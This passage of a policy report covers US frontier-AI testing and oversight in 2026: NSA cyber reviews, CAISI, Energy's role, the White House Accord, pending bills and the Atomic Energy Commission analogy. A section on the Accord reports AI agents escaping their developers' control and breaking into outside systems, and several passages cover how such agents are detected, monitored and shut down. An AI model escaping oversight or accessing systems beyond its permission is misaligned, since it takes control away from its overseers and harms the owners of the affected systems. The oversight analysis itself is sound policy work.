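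Officials have described the reach of the process differently. Sacks said in June that it should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not each new version of an existing model. In August, NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The two positions are compatible if NSA examines every model and designates only a few, but that would be a much larger program than the one Sacks described.

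The reasons for keeping CAISI's test questions secret also apply here, but they do not justify keeping the procedure secret. Without revealing anything about a cyberattack, officials could publish whom a developer should contact, how long NSA has to decide and how a company can dispute the result. The order does not specify even whom to contact. It says only that developers may "engage the Federal Government", whereas Biden's memorandum had named the institute at NIST.

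Secrecy also makes it harder for smaller companies to take part, because a company that the White House did not brief has to decide whether to volunteer without having seen the terms. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or who the trusted partners are. The Congressional Research Service says the framework could miss dangerous models if important developers decline to take part, if NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short.

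Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI, at least, has continued to work with Britain. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. But OpenAI may have arranged those tests before August, so they do not show whether the framework allows such sharing.

### GPT-5.6 and the government

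OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is an example of how such a review can work, although it came before the agencies had finished the framework. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. Officials then asked the company to start with a limited release, and on June 26 OpenAI gave the model to roughly 20 customers.

Accounts differ on who chose the customers. Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) describes them as approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that it told officials who they were. But Altman's complaint about the government picking customers suggests that officials had some influence over the choice.

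OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The agencies had not yet set a threshold of their own. On July 8, 12 days into the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

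Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained what officials learned in those 12 days or why they were satisfied. The public also does not know which official made the decision. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the administration was deciding company by company, with no law, process or oversight.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. It notes that Trump promised not to require licenses, then Commerce shut down Anthropic's models, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a delay it openly disliked. Officials then permitted the full launch. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what could happen to a company the administration considered uncooperative.

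This reading is persuasive about the pressure on developers, but it is less certain that every company now needs approval, because OpenAI is only one example and had its own reasons for a cautious launch. The center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It objects more strongly to the lack of protections. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no announced way to appeal, whereas a company applying for an ordinary license usually knows the criteria and can appeal a refusal.

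The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The center gives the example of a president who lets one political party, but not the other, use a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the published rules would not prevent it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST consult NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organization does. A water utility could then find out whether it qualifies, and outsiders could notice if officials favored a less suitable applicant.

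### Whether NSA should decide

The first argument for NSA is its experience. Its staff break into foreign computer networks and help defend American ones, so they know which defenses stop a skilled attacker. When CAISI and its British partner tested Kimi K3, they used a simulated network with no human defenders. NSA can probably build more realistic tests, and it can compare a model's methods with those of foreign hackers it has been watching. It also has cleared staff, secure computers and a large budget. According to a leaked document, that budget was $10.8 billion in 2013, more than a thousand times what CAISI has now. Biden had already asked NSA to run classified cyber tests, so Trump mainly changed who makes the decision.

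The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official now sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If NSA sets the threshold too high, a dangerous model would get through without the early access period, and if it sets the threshold too low, harmless models would go through a pointless review. Nobody outside the process could notice either mistake.

Even with a sensible threshold, testers can misclassify a model if they run too few trials. Suppose NSA covers any model that completes a simulated attack in at least half of its attempts. A model with a 40% success rate should not be covered, but in ten attempts it would still have about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times. In 100 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least 50 times would be less than 3%. An outside statistician could catch this problem from the number of attempts alone, without seeing the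 simulated network or learning how the model attacked it.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as assessors. It suggests centers at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on funding from the AI developers whose models they would assess. The government would still make the final decision, after the centers had checked the evidence.

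This would make the assessors independent of developers, but not necessarily of NSA. The Defense Department sponsors the centers, and the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses works mainly for NSA. Energy's laboratories might be better suited to some of the work, because they answer to a different department and also have cleared staff. CAISI could also do it, but would need more people.

NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it uses software flaws to spy on other countries. An agency that learns of a new flaw from a model has to choose between telling the software's maker and keeping the flaw secret for its own use. NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a stolen tool that exploited it. Attackers then used the tool in WannaCry, malware that infected hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted British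 hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it.

Storing so much in one place is also risky. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target the model details and cyber threat data that the government collects under the order. The agencies must protect developers' models against theft and misuse by insiders, and respect limits on their own use of the models. But the order leaves the details to the framework, so the public cannot tell how strict the limits are.

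On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI instead called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder notes that such a rule would favor large companies that can afford the reviews. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review models, around the time officials told CAISI to pause its public reports.

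NSA is the right agency to run classified cyber tests because no civilian office could match its knowledge of real attacks, but that does not mean it should be the only judge of the results. Under Biden, NSA shared its findings with an institute that had no intelligence role, which was an advantage. Trump could recover much of that advantage by requiring the director to consult CAISI on each decision and letting outside assessors review the tests.

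### Memorandum 11 and Energy's part

On June 5, three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which deals mainly with the government's own use of AI for national security. It directed national security agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. Like Energy's laboratories, these agencies are therefore customers of the companies whose models NSA tests.

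The memorandum also gave Energy a role in protecting AI, which it does not have under Executive Order 14409. The Secretary of Energy is to work with the Secretary of Defense, the director of national intelligence and the director of NSA to help companies secure data centers and advanced AI technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, this help could include information sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support. For example, an Energy laboratory might try to steal a dummy set of model weights from a company's servers and then explain how it got in.

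Companies can decline this help, and the agencies have no new power to set security requirements. But the four officials could agree on common security terms for data center leases at both Energy and Defense sites, which would prevent a developer from choosing the department with the weaker terms.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, AI agents escaped their developers' control and broke into outside systems, which drew attention to a different risk. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding".

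On December 3, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. They will also announce how they plan to detect models that get into computer systems unexpectedly. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum controls in place, and each will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

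Like the corporate accounting rules Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, the plan relies on internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees. But Congress made the accounting rules mandatory and created a board to inspect the auditors. Under the Accord, companies hire their own auditors, and the terms made public so far do not include anyone to inspect the auditors' work. Auditors also need a standard to judge companies against. The ten practices for escaped agents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October could be the start of one, but like the Accord, they are voluntary.

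On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that it answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Force has 120 days, or until around February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role in managing them.

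Clayton is a corporate lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but he knows how audits and board oversight work. He has argued that "the risk of not being first is high" because the country that leads in AI can deal with its dangers better. This suggests he will judge any safety measure partly by how much it slows American companies. His mandate is broader than intelligence, since the Force is to consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

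The Justice Department created its own task force on November 5 to work with Clayton against foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters who exploit AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

In December the security agencies also took the public lead on cryptography, a subject NIST knows well. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. On December 2 the national cyber director's office, NSA and CISA said jointly that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports. The agencies did not identify the affected systems. NIST, which sets the encryption standards for civilian agencies, was not part of the joint statement, though it may well have helped with the assessment.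 Even so, after NSA's part in the flawed random number generator, a reassurance about encryption would probably be more credible with NIST's name on it.

### Who led on each risk in late 2026

The table shows the main division of work. Agencies usually have legal authority to test a model but not to require the developer to provide it.

| Risk | Lead agency | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Help with nuclear weapons | NNSA | Atomic Energy Act, which controls the secret information; the developer's consent |
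| Help with chemical or biological weapons | CAISI, with experts from Energy and other agencies | NIST's statutory AI mission; voluntary agreements |
| Cyberattacks, classified testing | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | Executive Order 14409; the developer's consent |
| Cyberattacks, unclassified testing | CAISI | NIST's statutory AI mission; voluntary agreements |
| Software flaws that AI finds | Treasury | Executive Order 14409 |
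| Theft of models and attacks on data centers | Defense, Energy, the director of national intelligence and NSA jointly | Memorandum 11 |
| Agents that escape control | No single lead; companies monitor their own models | White House Accord and voluntary guidance |
| Chips reaching China's military | BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Criminal use of AI | Justice Department | Existing criminal laws on hacking and fraud |

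Cyber risk now has a more formal process than biological risk. A model that is mediocre at hacking but gives excellent advice on growing viruses would fall below NSA's threshold, so the 30-day access period and the early release to trusted partners would not apply. This is odd, since a dangerous virus could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. CAISI can still test such a model if the developer has signed an agreement, and can warn the developer about what it finds.

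Departments can appeal decisions on chip export licenses, but there is also no similar public procedure for settling disagreements about AI models. Nobody has said what happens if CAISI considers a model too dangerous to release and NSA does not, or which agency's judgment the developer should follow. The Super Intelligence Force could propose an appeal procedure for these cases in its report.

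## Proposals for a permanent legal basis

Most federal testing of frontier models depends on developers' consent and on instructions that a president or cabinet secretary can withdraw. Congress could put it on a firmer footing by passing a law. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress might first consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require tests before release. Sponsors of the main bills have given both answers:

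| Bill | Who tests | Mandatory? | Trigger | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | CAISI | No | Developer's consent | None for declining | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI, with shared testbeds at Energy's laboratories | No | Developer's consent | None for declining | In the Senate since February 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft (safety rules now in the FRONTIER Act) | Licensed private auditors | Yes | In the draft, training above 10^26 operations by a company with over $50 million in revenue | Civil penalties | In a House committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
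| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | Yes | Training above 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day | In a Senate committee; no action by June 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under rules from Commerce | Yes | Release of a model that meets Commerce's definition | Generally no launch until the developer follows NSA's recommendations | In two House committees since November 2026 |

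None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber. Any that have not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Writing CAISI into law

Congress has never formally authorized CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A commerce secretary could therefore close it about as easily as Howard Lutnick renamed it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it is unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also supports giving CAISI a basis in law, but he wants it to concentrate on standards. Obernolte emphasizes model evaluation more, because the agencies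 that regulate particular industries could use the results.

Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for six years, twice CAISI's current budget, Roll Call reports. He called this insufficient and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. He withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the committee approved the bill unanimously.

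The Senate bill has two sponsors from each party, and a committee approved an earlier version in 2024. The bill would expand the government's authority to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. NIST, Energy and the National Science Foundation would coordinate testbeds for examining what AI systems can and cannot do, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*.

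Such a law would protect CAISI's existence better than its independence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much broader draft, would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint CAISI's director. The appointment clause sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so it would not have protected the director whom the administration fired after four days.

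### The Great American AI Act and private auditors

Obernolte released the draft on June 4, 2026 with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and set binding safety rules for frontier developers. Because the rules' coverage depends on revenue, a startup that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing would be exempt.

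The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model could do this in three ways:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight
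- evading the control of its developer or user

Licensed private organizations would audit developers' safety plans. An auditor would have to judge whether a developer had done enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model might speed up vaccine research but also slightly raise the chance of a man-made epidemic. Nobody can measure either the benefit or the risk well, so two honest auditors could easily disagree. If developers can choose their auditors, they have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

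Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system, argues that competing auditors will improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. It also argues that the government can revoke the license of an auditor whose work fails. But revoking a license after a disaster does little for the victims, and Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

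The draft would also override state laws on how developers build models. This provision would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still regulate how people use AI. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the override, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Their objection has some force because the draft would replace existing state safety laws with a federal system of auditors that has yet to be created.

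Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft's sponsors split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced in July. In September Obernolte still hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Trahan has since begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

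### Mandatory tests by the government

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the government to do the testing itself. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program of classified tests. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model.

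The minimum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. That is 73% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but less than 1% for one that earns $50 billion. A large developer might decide to pay it, although the bill sets no maximum.

A model would not have to pass the tests. Energy would report the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but it could not stop a developer that takes part from releasing a dangerous model. The bill also gives Energy no deadline for finishing the tests. If taking part includes waiting for the results, slow testing could delay a launch indefinitely. Otherwise, a developer could launch the model the day after handing over the weights.

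Some of the definitions are too broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which chatbots often do harmlessly. Energy would also have to measure risks to civil liberties and labor markets, which its weapons scientists know little about.

Within 360 days, Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include licensing or a new agency. It would also develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks and might escape their control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" and notes that it provides no new money. Energy would therefore have to take staff and computers from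 other work.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a stricter bill on November 10, 2026. Commerce would write the rules, and NSA would test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. NSA would have 30 days for this, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to follow NSA's recommendations before launch, but could launch without them if the government missed its deadline.

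That deadline protects developers from endless delay, but an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through by default. The bill would close the gap in Executive Order 14409, which does not count a model's biological abilities. But NSA is an odd choice to judge them, because its expertise is in codes and computer networks. Gottheimer says private testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. He is right about classified tests, though private companies already do much of the unclassified biology testing.

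Other bills cover narrower subjects. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST write voluntary standards for protecting models from distillation (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). The board could recommend changes but not enforce them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). A Senate bill would direct the Pentagon to create reporting requirements for its large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

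### The defense authorization bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for half a century, so members often attach other measures to it. The National AI Initiative Act, which gave NIST and Energy their statutory AI programs, became law this way. By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version of the 2027 bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

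Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three measures on chips to the final text. One of these, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would indefinitely bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. Senator Elizabeth Warren says the second would stop exports of chipmaking equipment to China and the third would tag American chips so that officials can tell which country they reach.

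The remote access ban would matter most for Commerce's legal position, since BIS's earlier advice casts doubt on its power to regulate rented chips. A statutory ban would also be harder for a future commerce secretary to loosen than a BIS rule. But the White House could still lobby for changes. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got Congress to drop a similar measure that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for AI chips. The reported agreement covers only chips and chipmaking equipment, so it would not change the testing of frontier models.

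### A National AI Laboratory

A law requiring Commerce to test AI models would not by itself supply the experts to do it. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes that Commerce sponsor a National AI Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center like most of Energy's laboratories. The laboratory could hire faster than a government office and pay salaries above the civil service cap.

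The laboratory would study how to evaluate models, look for security flaws, help write standards, and advise on which chips and models need export controls. CAISI would oversee it. The Federation suggests two possible sizes:

| | Prototype | Full laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | dozens | about 700, if it matched the Software Engineering Institute |
| Yearly cost | a few tens of millions of dollars | about $130 million on the same comparison |
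| Work | a few important tasks, to prove the idea | all of the tasks above, and leadership on international standards |

The Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center at Carnegie Mellon University, spends about $186,000 a year per employee, including buildings and computers. Civil service pay is capped at a little under $200,000, so matching the salary of a new PhD who earns twice that in industry would cost nearly $400,000 in pay alone. For $130 million, Commerce could employ 700 people at ordinary research salaries or far fewer at industry salaries.

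The Federation hopes that researchers will accept less money for the freedom to publish and work on hard problems. It points out that many senior people in industry have looked for university jobs even though the salaries are much lower. That freedom could attract a core of good scientists, but probably fewer of the engineers who know how the newest models work.

Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up. For the existing cybersecurity center, the government published its first notice in April 2013 and signed the contract with MITRE in September 2014. Commerce would first have to show that no existing center could do the work and that its own staff could judge the new center's performance. Eighteen months is a long time in AI, roughly the gap between the government's report on OpenAI's o1 and the launch of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

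The prototype is the better first step because, before committing to the larger budget, Commerce could find out whether good researchers will join. More money for CAISI would help sooner. Neither the laboratory nor a larger CAISI could force a reluctant developer to hand over its model.

### Commerce or Energy

Commerce has a better relationship with developers than Energy does. Several have signed testing agreements with CAISI, and OpenAI has asked Congress to make CAISI's tests mandatory for the most powerful models. NIST also has long experience writing tests that competing companies accept. But CAISI's budget is tiny, and Commerce lost some of the developers' trust in 2026 by shutting down Anthropic's models. A company that shows CAISI a weakness in its model now has to consider that BIS, in the same department, may use it as grounds for a license requirement.

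Commerce also promotes AI. It runs the American AI Exports Program, and CAISI has to oppose foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. A report that an American model is unsafe would give foreign buyers a reason to choose another supplier. The new laboratory in the Federation's proposal would have the same conflict, because it would supply expertise for export promotion as well as find security flaws.

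Energy could start classified tests sooner because it has the staff, computers and guarded sites. According to the findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill that did not pass, its laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. However, Energy has less broad experience than CAISI in testing commercial models, and it too works with the companies it would judge, as partners in the Genesis Mission and as suppliers of models to its laboratories.

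The sensible division is for CAISI to run unclassified tests and work with developers, while Energy's laboratories do the work that requires classified information or dangerous materials. The departments planned a similar division in 2024, and a statute could guarantee funding and the sharing of results. Even with a statute, both departments would still have an interest in favorable findings about American AI.

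### The Atomic Energy Commission

The government has faced a conflict before between promoting a technology and regulating it. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and also to license reactors and keep them safe. The commission helped pay for reactor research and wanted the industry it regulated to succeed.

The conflict soon caused trouble. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the commission to publish its advisers' reports on reactors. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, but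 the accident did not harm the public.

By the early 1970s the dispute had moved to the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core after a pipe breaks. In small tests in Idaho, much of the cooling water never reached the simulated core. The commission held hearings for more than a year, and researchers from its Oak Ridge and Idaho laboratories testified that they doubted its assurances. Some said its reactor development division, which paid for their work, had restricted what they could report. The commission had separated its licensing staff from its development staff in 1961, but both still answered to the same commissioners.

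In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and reactor development and weapons to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy three years later. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would have a similar dual role, promoting AI and judging its dangers.

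The comparison is strongest for unfavorable findings. Officials withheld the Fermi report because it threatened a project they wanted, and the Trump administration could withhold CAISI's findings on American models for the same reason. The 1957 remedy would work here too. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation after the model's release, omitting anything that would help an attacker.

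The comparison between CAISI and the Atomic Energy Commission holds less well for regulatory power. The commission could refuse a license and had to be trusted not to grant one too easily. CAISI cannot refuse anything, so a conflict of interest can distort its advice but not a licensing decision. The commission had also helped create the nuclear industry, while AI companies grew largely without the Department of Commerce.

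A biased judgment is more harmful in AI than in nuclear power, because inspectors can return to a reactor for decades and shut it down if they made a mistake, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. However, the commission's laboratories knew at least as much about reactors as the companies did, whereas AI developers know far more about their models than the government does. A regulator that kept its distance from developers might be independent but know too little about their models.

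### A new agency

A separate agency would avoid both departments' conflicts of interest because it would not promote exports, as Commerce does, or run laboratories, as Energy does. Congress could let it pay more than civil service salaries, give it a bipartisan commission, and authorize it to settle disagreements among CAISI, NNSA and NSA. Developers would also have a single place to submit models and a single place to appeal.

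Separating regulation from promotion did not solve every problem in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited many of the Atomic Energy Commission's staff, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced it. Critics in industry complain of the opposite fault, that a regulator with only one duty has little reason to consider the burdens its caution imposes. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The commission structure does not guarantee independence either, since President Trump fired one of its members in June 2025.

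A new AI agency would also compete with CAISI and the national laboratories for the same few experts, and it would need the Department of Energy's permission to see nuclear secrets. Creating one makes more sense later, once the government has skilled testers to transfer to it.

### The case against any mandatory scheme

Opponents of mandatory testing doubt that the tests are good enough to carry legal consequences. Results can depend heavily on which attacks the testers try, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed, so a model could pass one month and fail the next without changing. The threshold of 10^26 operations is also a crude measure of danger. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would let Energy propose a better definition, but both chambers would have to pass a resolution approving it, and the president would have to sign the resolution or Congress would have to override his veto.

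Delay can also do harm. Defenders have as much need as attackers for a model that finds software flaws, and waiting is harder for small companies than for large ones. A foreign developer that publishes its weights online could ignore the rules, and Energy would be unlikely to collect the fine. Finally, a president could use the power to approve models against companies he disliked.

The last objection is serious, but officials already pressure developers and have no published criteria for doing so, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June 2026. A statute could limit this pressure by setting deadlines, requiring written reasons and letting developers appeal to a court. It would also have to restrict Commerce's use of export controls to pressure developers, or officials could bypass the statute.

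Doubts about measurement are a better argument against letting the government block models than against requiring developers to provide them for testing. Testers learn by examining models, and the developers that decline to take part may be the ones whose models most need testing. A law that required access before release, with a deadline and a published summary, would cover those developers without making release depend on an uncertain score. If Congress also wanted to let officials block releases, it could limit that power to models that clearly help with mass killing and require officials to defend the decision before a judge within days.

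Even that modest law would be hard to pass. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), so the sponsors will probably need either Trump's support or many Republican votes.
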